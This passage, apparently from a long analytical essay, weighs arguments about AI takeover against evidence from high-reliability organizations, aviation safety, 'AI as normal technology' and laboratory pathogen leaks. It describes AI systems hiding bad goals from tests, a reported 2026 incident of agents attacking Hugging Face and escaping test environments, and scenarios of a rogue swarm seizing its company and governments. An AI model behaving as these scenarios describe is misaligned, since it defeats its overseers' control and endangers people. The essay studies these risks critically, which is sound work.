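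(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.198,

or 19.8%, so the test has told its overseers almost nothing. A stuck valve can't do this. The numbers are only illustrative, and researchers who could read a system's goals directly from its internal workings would escape the problem. They can't yet do this reliably.

### Enough power to win

A system might have bad goals and hide them well, yet be too weak to do much about them. Bostrom therefore needs what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". He thinks one system could get it if AI improved fast enough, and he describes the speed with a simple formula:

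rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays the same, the system's intelligence grows exponentially.

A short lead matters more when AI capability grows faster. Suppose two projects are on the same exponential curve, with one six months ahead. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is 2^(6/24), or about 1.2, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 2^6, or 64, times as capable. Nobody can measure intelligence in such units, but the example shows why Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, several systems and governments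 could keep one another in check.

Kaplan objects that improvement always levels off, since no browser can fetch a page before its user asks. Improvement must level off somewhere, but that is no reason to expect it to stop near human ability. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's shorter statement of the argument, cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best.

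Go has fixed rules, though, and a program can practice it millions of times, which nobody can do with overthrowing a government. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks it unlikely that rogue AI will ever use military force to overthrow governments, and argues that hard power is much more difficult to seize than many in AI safety suggest. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now. A plan with 50 steps, each of which works 95% of the time, succeeds only about 8% of the time unless the planner can notice and repair its own mistakes. Skorburg expects the gap to close eventually.

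Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anyone can say in advance how a superintelligence would win. A beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the moves either, but can predict the result. The analogy is fair, but it assumes that the contest is enough like chess for the better thinker to win reliably, even from a poor starting position, and Steckler doubts this.

### No second try

Engineers usually learn from failure by building something, watching it break and building a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can do this with superintelligence, because the first system able to defeat humanity is the first real test of whether it would. Every earlier test takes place while people can still switch the system off. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve when something breaks. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's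 software used imperial units and another team's expected metric ones.

The probe is a good example of having only one try, but it fits poorly with the claim that only a superior intelligence makes a loss final. The probe had no opponent, and an ordinary mistake and about 100 million miles of empty space were enough to make its loss final. Yudkowsky and Soares argue only that building a superintelligence with current methods would be sufficient for human extinction. Bostrom, who has also written about nuclear war and engineered pathogens as existential risks, does not claim that superintelligence is necessary. Supporting that stronger claim requires a comparison with what mindless disasters can do.

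In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful about learning from practice. He thinks that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of dangerous behavior was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. On this account, developers have many chances to learn before a failure would be final. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the lessons may fail once a system is strong enough to defeat humanity, because it may behave differently when it can win. Testing this directly would risk the very loss of control that everyone wants to avoid. But systems too weak to win misbehaved openly in 2026, which gave developers some warning that a perfectly patient, scheming system would not have given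 them.

### How capable would it have to be?

Many people who share the worry think that something well short of superintelligence could be dangerous enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), sets three conditions:

- *Advanced capability:* the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
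- *Agentic planning:* it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness:* that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what it would gain by having power over people.

A system could meet all three without being a superintelligence, since it might still be worse than an average person at plenty of things.

Carlsmith then multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. He gave a 65% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, 80% that people would have strong incentives to build them, and 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones. He gave 65% to some of these systems seeking power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage, 40% to this growing until humanity is permanently disempowered, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe:

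0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He later raised the total from 5% to more than 10%. The figures are personal judgments, and the date now looks very late. Most usefully, he treats a trillion-dollar disaster and a permanent one separately, and gives only a 40% chance that the first would grow into the second.

Amodei's September 2026 essay describes a danger that needs less capability still. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents about as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The swarm would have to be extremely good at hacking and staying hidden, but not at everything. Amodei puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to keep growing if AI gets more powerful without the necessary guardrails. This would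 be a historic disaster, but people could probably recover from it. Amodei is also much less fatalistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

Paul Christiano, who described the slow and fast failures in *What failure looks like*, has a far more powerful system in mind. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots". Even the president of the United States could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that even if they didn't, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination.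 If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip".

A week later, Christiano gave shorter-term estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He sees a reasonable chance that developers will have systems "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year, and thinks people would have very little chance of controlling them. Such systems would come close to the standard definition of superintelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his practical test, which is whether AI could overthrow the government.

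Christiano puts the risk of takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. Without a slowdown, he sees maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the chance of a takeover given superintelligence is then more than 0.10 / 0.33, or about 30%. So he treats superintelligence as very dangerous, but his figures don't imply that it would certainly take over.

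Amodei and Christiano are both worried about the next 6 to 12 months, but they describe different dangers. Amodei's botnet would require great skill at one kind of task and might do terrible damage that people could repair. The takeover Christiano describes would be permanent, but it would require superiority at almost everything.

### Two meanings of losing control

People who cite past accidents as evidence for AI catastrophe sometimes argue like this:

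1. People lose control of dangerous technologies all the time.
2. AI is a dangerous technology, so people will probably lose control of it.
3. Losing control of AI could end humanity.
4. So people will probably do something that could end humanity.

The argument equivocates on "lose control". In the first line, the phrase means that a technology does something its owners didn't intend, often briefly, but in the third line it means that nobody can ever get control back. Similarly, people fall all the time and a fall can kill you, but most falls are from standing height, so we can learn very little from them about the risk of falling off a cliff.

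One reply is that a weak loss can lead to a strong one. Steckler quotes this argument from Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face incident. As companies hand more work to agents, a rogue swarm could come to run the AI company and the development of future systems. By then governments and armed forces might depend fully on those systems, which would make it possible to "seize hard power". *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a similar scenario from Christiano, in which a swarm gains effective control of its own company and copies itself outside it. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and later overthrow the American government.

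The reply succeeds only if every step in it holds. People must fail to notice the swarm or fail to remove it. The swarm must keep its hold on the company while staff are still reading its work and paying for its electricity. Governments must come to depend on its successors, and those successors must be able to turn that dependence into force. The early steps look plausible, since agents have already escaped from test environments and gone unnoticed for a time. The last step is the most doubtful. Armies do buy AI, but an army can rely on software to plan its supplies without letting it give orders to soldiers. Christiano's version partly avoids this problem by assuming that the copies are superhuman by then.

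The reply shows that the conclusion is possible, but the argument from history still fails. An escaped virus isn't evidence about whether a swarm could go from running a company to running a country, because viruses don't seek control of either. Past accidents are evidence that the first link will sometimes fail, but people stopped those accidents or they burned out, and nothing was trying to carry them further. Everything after the first link depends on how capable the AI is and what it is trying to do, so Carlsmith's 40% for this stage is based on judgment about such systems rather than a count of accidents.

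Ordinary failures may also make a takeover harder to prevent. Christiano thinks weak security would make a slowdown very hard, because a rival could steal the models or the methods for building them and race ahead. Such a theft would be an ordinary security failure. It would not end humanity, but it might remove the last chance to stop an AI that could.

### Conquest as a precedent

Writers on AI takeover often cite conquests in which a small group gained lasting power over a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish arrival in Mexico mainly to illustrate surprise, since people who had never seen a gun could not have planned for one.

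The cases do show that a newcomer with few resources of its own can threaten a large, established society. Cortés conquered Mexico with an army he recruited mostly there, from peoples who hated Aztec rule. An AI system with no body might likewise recruit people who wanted money or thought it would help them against their enemies.

The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs they conquered, so the conquest is poor evidence that superior intelligence wins. They had steel, horses, gunpowder, experience of war on another continent and, above all, smallpox, which they neither planned nor understood. If anything, the conquest supports Carlsmith's lower bar, because a modest advantage in a few areas was enough, and it counts against the idea that only a vastly superior mind could make a defeat last. Disease was also a major cause of the defeat, which supports those who fear ordinary pathogens.

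The famous conquests are also a biased sample. Few people know about the Norse settlers who gave up on Newfoundland, and Ethiopia's defeat of an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 gets much less attention in this literature than Pizarro. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, inflicting heavy losses. An estimate of how often a small, better-equipped force wins would have to include these cases too.

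The conquests were not all final, either. India became independent in 1947, after nearly two centuries of British domination. The Aztec state never came back, but well over a million people still speak its language. Conquest was a catastrophe for these peoples and ended in extinction for some others, but many survived, partly because their conquerors needed them as workers and taxpayers. A superintelligence with its own robots might not need anyone, so the survival of conquered peoples may not be reassuring in its case.

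A comparison with chimpanzees fits the argument better. They are stronger than people, yet they now survive largely where people let them, because people are more intelligent. But humans needed tens of thousands of years of accumulated tools and culture to reach that position, so the comparison supports the claim that the more intelligent side ends up in charge much better than it supports a takeover within a year.

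### Why better safety management does not satisfy them

People who hold this view accept independent barriers and franker reporting, but they think such measures are suited to accidental failures. A capable opponent would search for a single fault that defeats every barrier and exploit it at the best moment. Accident investigation has a similar limit, because it works only if people are still able to investigate afterward.

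Bostrom divides the remedies into limits on what a system can do, such as sealing it off from the world, and ways of giving it the right motives. He regards the limits as temporary at best, since people build powerful systems to use them. Developers must therefore get the motives right, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how. They want an international treaty to halt the race to superintelligence. It would ban anyone from holding as few as nine of 2024's most advanced AI chips without international monitoring, and governments would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center.

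Kaplan replies that no test distinguishes a superintelligent system from present ones, and that a large data center might be streaming films. Counting chips avoids having to define intelligence, but it puts a great many harmless users under supervision. Kaplan instead proposes setting benevolent AI against malevolent AI. That seems sensible against criminals, but it assumes that developers can make a powerful system reliably benevolent, which is the point in dispute.

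People who think a less capable AI could make the loss final see more value in ordinary management. Amodei wants outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks, and has committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. After that, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states as well. He hopes to gain time, because he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment.

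Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. He thinks fixing this would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12, and that superintelligence might take about as long.

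## The view that institutions can contain ordinary failures

A third group of writers accepts that accidents will keep happening but thinks competent institutions notice most failures early, repair the damage and change their practices, so the failures stay small. Much of their evidence comes from places where Perrow's theory would predict disaster.

### Organizations that seldom fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that had to avoid serious failures. They chose the federal air traffic control system, flight operations on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a Californian power grid that included a nuclear plant. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes the puzzle that these organizations were far more reliable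 than theories of organization predicted they could be.

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) write that, of everything the group studied, flying from aircraft carriers came closest to the "edge of the envelope". Jets land at short intervals on a moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and very young sailors. According to Rochlin and colleagues, the work is so complicated that no one person could know every task needed to do it safely.

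One explanation for the good record is redundancy, of people as well as equipment. Several people watch each landing and listen to the same radio circuits, so somebody usually catches a mistake. The carriers also let expertise override rank. When flying is busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor who sees danger can stop a landing. This flexibility surprised Rochlin and colleagues, who had expected the crew to go by the book because a carrier's formal hierarchy is steep. Air traffic controllers show similar flexibility when traffic is heavy, gathering behind the colleague under most strain to help watch the screen.

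Constant rehearsal makes this possible. Because sailors keep rotating off the ship, the crew is always training newcomers, and the veterans relearn the procedures by teaching them.

The psychologist Karl Weick, who joined the research later, emphasized attention to small signs of trouble, which he and Kathleen Sutcliffe called "preoccupation with failure". In one story they tell, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool. The next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor, who in many workplaces would have had good reason to keep quiet.

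An aircraft carrier is centralized at some times of day and decentralized at others, which partly answers Perrow, who thought that a large organization could not be both at once.

The two sides could both be right. Rochlin and colleagues concede that the idea of "normal" accidents seems well grounded in experience and theory. They claim that good organization can make such accidents very rare, while Perrow claims that it can't eliminate them. The physician Richard Cook roughly combines the two positions in *How Complex Systems Fail*. He argues that layers of defense stop most failures, but that a complex system always contains several hidden flaws and keeps running partly because people work around them.

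The difficulty is knowing how rare the accidents are, because a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 10 organizations each run for 30 years without a catastrophe. If each had a 1% chance of one every year, the chance of seeing none at all would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

So 300 years of combined operation without a failure is barely enough evidence to rule out a risk of 1% a year, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure soon becomes large. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using American nuclear command, a harder case because a single failure there could do enormous damage.

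Another reason for caution is that the Berkeley researchers studied only parts of organizations. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are only one of an aircraft carrier's jobs and may not be typical of the rest. Good habits can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing vessel, killing nine people. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF 2003), crew members whose jobs required them to question the captain's actions did not, and a highly reliable culture became unreliable within hours.

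### What aviation learned, and when it didn't

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that institutions can keep learning for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated how likely an airline passenger was to be killed on a flight, anywhere in the world:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
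| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk to each air passenger has roughly halved every decade, or fallen faster. A small yearly risk that keeps falling at this rate never adds up to a near certainty. Total deaths have also fallen, though more slowly, because people fly far more than they did in 1970.

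After a plane crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what went wrong, and regulators can make every airline fix it. Pilots report their own mistakes confidentially, under rules that protect them from most punishment. But Kroll and colleagues repeat an industry saying that checklists are "written in blood", because people died before the industry learned these lessons.

Failures still happen, but aviation usually has a safe way to stop. Banik (2026), in *When One Glitch Grounds Everything*, describes a communications fault on 13 November 2026 that affected all 22 American centers that control aircraft en route. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for just over four hours, and about 600 flights had to divert. This was a clear case of common-cause failure, and it mainly caused delays. It also happened partly because an earlier lesson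 was not learned. Pande (2026), in *The Preparedness Paradox*, recalls a similar failure in 2009, after which a government inspector warned that the network was still vulnerable.

The response to the first Boeing 737 MAX crash was a much more serious failure to learn. That crash, off Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and investigators soon suspected the flight-control software. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

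Boeing also drew the wrong lesson from an earlier success. Kroll and colleagues describe how the company argued to regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the system on the MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing did not explain these differences to pilots.

Regulators eventually grounded every Boeing 737 MAX for more than a year and a half. The institutions failed badly, but they were then able to contain the failure because an airliner crash rarely kills many people beyond those on board and a grounded airliner is harmless.

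### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this kind of thinking to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which still allows for enormous change. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might escape human control.

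Narayanan and Kapoor argue that talk of "intelligence" conflates capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but vastly more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to turn into power, because people decide what each system is allowed to access. An AI that is brilliant at chemistry but can't order any chemicals is capable without being very powerful.

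People who hold this view therefore focus on restricting access, monitoring what systems do and building automatic cutoffs, the kinds of limits Bostrom regards as temporary at best. Some of the tools already exist in older industries. Barrett and colleagues, for example, adapted their accident analysis so risk managers could trace how control might fail in the AI systems they run.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. Companies must build products around each new method, and then customers must change how they work. Electric generators had been running for nearly 40 years before factories got much benefit from them, because owners first had to redesign the factory floor. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

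Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

To prevent accidents, they rely on market pressure, with regulation filling the gaps. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that bankruptcy is little comfort if a company is so big that its failure takes civilization down too, so they propose preventing any company from becoming that powerful.

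"AI as Normal Technology" argues that developers can't prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. The main defenses should therefore come later, in spam filters, secure browsers, and the screening of orders for materials that could be used in a biological weapon.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over bans and licenses meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because such restrictions leave society exposed if one model leaks. They acknowledge that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever arrived.

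The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) clarifies that slow adoption may protect jobs but doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who don't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything. Safety from misuse depends on whether defenders prepare in time, and the paper calls the American government's record on this underwhelming.

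### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The 2025 essay answered fears of runaway AI by arguing that a system has to behave well in less important jobs before people trust it with anything important. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, engineers would shut it down and redesign it.

But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. Nobody had granted them the power to attack another company. They got it by being good at hacking. With this skill, at least, a capable enough system can gain power without anyone granting it.

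In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and evaluating a model. They also admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. They now treat cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out on their own.

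But they have kept the framework. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so companies should be liable for what their agents do and be required to meet standards for organizing safety work. They also think events support their "continuity hypothesis", because the misbehavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The public still reacted fiercely.

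That is a fair point against anyone who expected no warning. It is weaker evidence about the future, because people are more likely to catch agents that are bad at hiding.

### From normal technology to normal regulation

Some writers argue that if the risks of AI resemble those of other technologies, ordinary regulation is enough and there is no need for special alarm. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, says we can control AI "through normal order". Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) accepts that AI is risky, but says the same of electricity, aviation, medicines and teenage drivers. It recommends finding out exactly where a risk arises before regulating, rather than treating "AI" as one thing.

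The recommendation is sensible, but the inference is weak, partly because ordinary regulation is often strict. Nobody may sell a new drug, or carry passengers in a new type of airliner, until a regulator has approved it. Narayanan and Kapoor list three criteria for an "extraordinary" intervention: it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. Some of the rules that made flying safe are extraordinary by the first criterion. If AI is like aviation, perhaps companies should need permission before they release a new model.

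Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are also technological risks, so a technological risk can still be huge. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also argue that nobody can put a sound probability on AI catastrophe, because there is no useful class of similar past events to count. If they are right, airliners' good safety record can't supply a probability either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects have been gradual, AI may not be continuous with earlier technologies.

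### Learning requires surviving

Kroll and colleagues agree that AI is an ordinary technology, but they draw a gloomier conclusion because AI companies lack the habits that made other industries safer. They describe a culture of permanent hurry in which nobody wants bad news. Their best example of resistance to bad news is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. Instead of acting on the result, the bank changed the model's assumptions, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

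Kroll and colleagues do give one example of success in the software industry. In site reliability engineering, managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and they delay new features when a service exceeds that limit. This works partly because an outage costs the company money. When the harm falls on outsiders, the company has less reason to stick to the limit, and Kroll and colleagues think regulators may have to enforce it.

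A more basic objection is that people can learn from an error only if they survive it. Suppose an industry needs 20 serious accidents to learn how to prevent them. If each accident has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe before the industry has learned is

1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02,

or 2%. If each has a one in 10 chance, it is 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or 88%. Aviation could afford to learn from crashes because none of them threatened civilization.

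High-reliability theorists can reply that they deliberately studied organizations that had to learn without having disasters. An aircraft carrier's crew, for example, learns from drills and from minor incidents such as lost tools. This seems right, but this kind of learning works best where small failures resemble large ones and the job changes little from year to year. Rochlin and colleagues describe carrier flying as a product of its history and continuity as much as its design. AI developers, by contrast, replace their technology every few months.

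Outsiders also have difficulty checking what AI companies have learned. Independent investigators get the flight recorders after an airliner crashes, but when an agent misbehaves in a company's own test, the public mostly depends on the company to reveal it. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that OpenAI knew of one incident for months without disclosing it. Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies would help, especially if they were free to publish what they found.

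### Could preventing small failures make the last one worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, raise a stranger objection, which is that containing failures might be harmful in itself. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, and it will let her fall from higher up, so you shouldn't give it to her. They then make the same argument about AI:

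1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which a reasonable-looking argument leads to the conclusion that we shouldn't make AI safer, which hardly anyone can accept. They say the argument doesn't apply to aircraft maintenance checklists, because checklists don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time. Some AI safety work does look as though it might have that effect on AI, though. Narayanan and Kapoor note that training models to avoid harmful answers was instrumental in making them commercial products.

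The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Suppose that without safety measures, AI is certain to have a failure that kills 10,000 people, the smallest event that Cappelen and colleagues would count. With safety measures, the failure would kill 15,000 but have only a 50% chance of happening. The measures reduce expected deaths from 10,000 to 7,500, so they are worth having. They backfire in this example only if the chance of failure stays above two thirds.

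Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people somewhere, and that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve as the possible damage grows. Some failure does seem likely if AI keeps growing more powerful forever, but people don't have to keep making it more powerful. A safety measure that slowed that growth could make the first failure smaller, which is the opposite of what the third premise says.

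The argument also considers only the first failure. People might learn from it and avoid worse ones later. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about every climb. This assumes that a fall leaves later climbs unchanged, which anyone who thinks people learn from failures would deny. The Hugging Face attack was a small failure, and it has already changed some minds, including Kapoor and Narayanan's, but it is less clear how much it has changed what companies do.

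The argument is most convincing against measures that suppress small failures while the underlying danger keeps growing. For much of the twentieth century, American foresters put out every fire they could, and dead wood built up until some fires were too big to stop. Foresters now set small, controlled fires. AI developers do something similar when they provoke agents into misbehaving in a closed test, but they need better containment than OpenAI had in July 2026.

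## How often dangerous germs have escaped from laboratories

The three views disagree first about how often containment fails. Laboratories that work with dangerous germs are a good test, because their accidents go back more than a century and some left evidence that nobody could hide. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, found reports of 70 accidental leaks between 1901 and 2024, from vaccine plants as well as research laboratories. Fifty-six of the leaks made people in the wider community ill, and 29 killed someone.

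### The influenza virus that came back

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared almost simultaneously in three parts of northern China. The Soviet Union was the first country to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), so people called it the Russian flu, and it soon spread around the world. It was mild, and nearly everyone who caught it was 26 or younger. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) cites a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal influenza. Still, 76% of the cadets at the US Air Force Academy fell ill within nine days.

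Older people were spared because the virus was genetically almost identical to samples from around 1950. H1N1 had died out among humans in 1957, and people old enough to have been exposed to it before then still had some immunity. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, so a strain that had been passing from person to person since 1950 would have changed a great deal by 1977. By far the most likely explanation is that this one had been kept in a freezer.

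It is less clear how the virus got out. Dhawan and colleagues treat its release as a laboratory accident. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that there had been one, and the WHO accepted their assurances that the laboratories concerned had either never kept H1N1 or not worked with it for a long time.

Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is more likely. A 1976 outbreak of swine influenza among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines. Soviet researchers had tested live, weakened influenza viruses on people, including almost 40,000 children. Many of the 1977 samples could not reproduce at higher temperatures, which is typical of strains weakened for vaccines. C. M. Chu, a leading Chinese virologist, told a colleague that the virus came from trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. The trial explanation is probably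 stronger, since a single accident would not easily account for three outbreaks at once, but the best testimony for it is secondhand.

If Rozo and Gronvall are right, no laboratory accident before COVID-19 is known to have caused a global epidemic. The episode would still be a loss of control, because the researchers gave people a virus and then could not stop it from spreading. *Adaptation of influenza viruses to human airway receptors* describes how the virus became a seasonal strain alongside the one already circulating.

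### Smallpox in Birmingham

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following summer Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught the disease. A laboratory on the floor below her was growing the virus. Doctors first suspected chickenpox, but once they recognized smallpox they isolated Parker and quarantined nearly 500 of her contacts, according to WHYY's *The tragic case of smallpox's final victim*. Parker died on 11 September 1978. Her mother also caught smallpox but survived, and the outbreak spread no further. Henry Bedson, the virologist responsible for the laboratory, killed himself during the outbreak.

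The microbiologist R. A. Shooter led an official inquiry, which reported to the government that December. He and his colleagues concluded that the virus had probably traveled on air currents up a service duct. According to the Birmingham Post, they also found that several laboratory workers lacked the required training and that Bedson had misled the WHO. He had told it that the laboratory's work was declining, when it had increased considerably as he hurried to finish before the laboratory closed.

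The government's safety regulator then prosecuted the university, but the court acquitted it after expert witnesses attacked the duct theory. Mortimer (2018), in a review of Mark Pallen's history of the outbreak, notes that Pallen has since proposed another explanation. So the source of the virus is much clearer than its route. The medical school had also had an earlier warning. In 1966, an outbreak of a milder form of smallpox had begun with another of its photographers.

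### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) later traced the outbreak to anthrax that had escaped from a military facility in the city. The evidence included a list of families who had received compensation, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with relatives.

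Meselson and colleagues identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. When they mapped where 66 of these 77 patients had probably spent their days, 60 fell within a narrow strip that ran about 4 kilometers south from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes for military reservists inside the strip. Those classes began on Monday 2 April, the only day before people fell ill when the reservists were there and the wind blew along the strip. The researchers concluded that the spores had escaped that day, and estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

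Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also said that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown toward the rest of the city. His estimate seems much too high. About 2% of the workers in a workshop 2.8 kilometers downwind died. Even if everyone in Sverdlovsk had faced the same risk, about 24,000 people would have died.

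Anthrax doesn't pass from person to person, so the outbreak ended within weeks. The authorities also gave out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but they went on blaming the meat for years. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause.

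### SARS, after the epidemic was over

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, spread to many countries in 2003 before health authorities stopped it that summer. Over the following months, the virus escaped from laboratories in three places.

In August 2003 a graduate student in Singapore caught SARS while working with West Nile virus. The samples were contaminated with the SARS virus, and investigators also found poor records, defective equipment and inadequate training. In December a military scientist in Taiwan caught SARS while hurriedly cleaning up a leak from a waste bag without proper protection, and then flew to a conference in Singapore. Neither patient infected anyone else.

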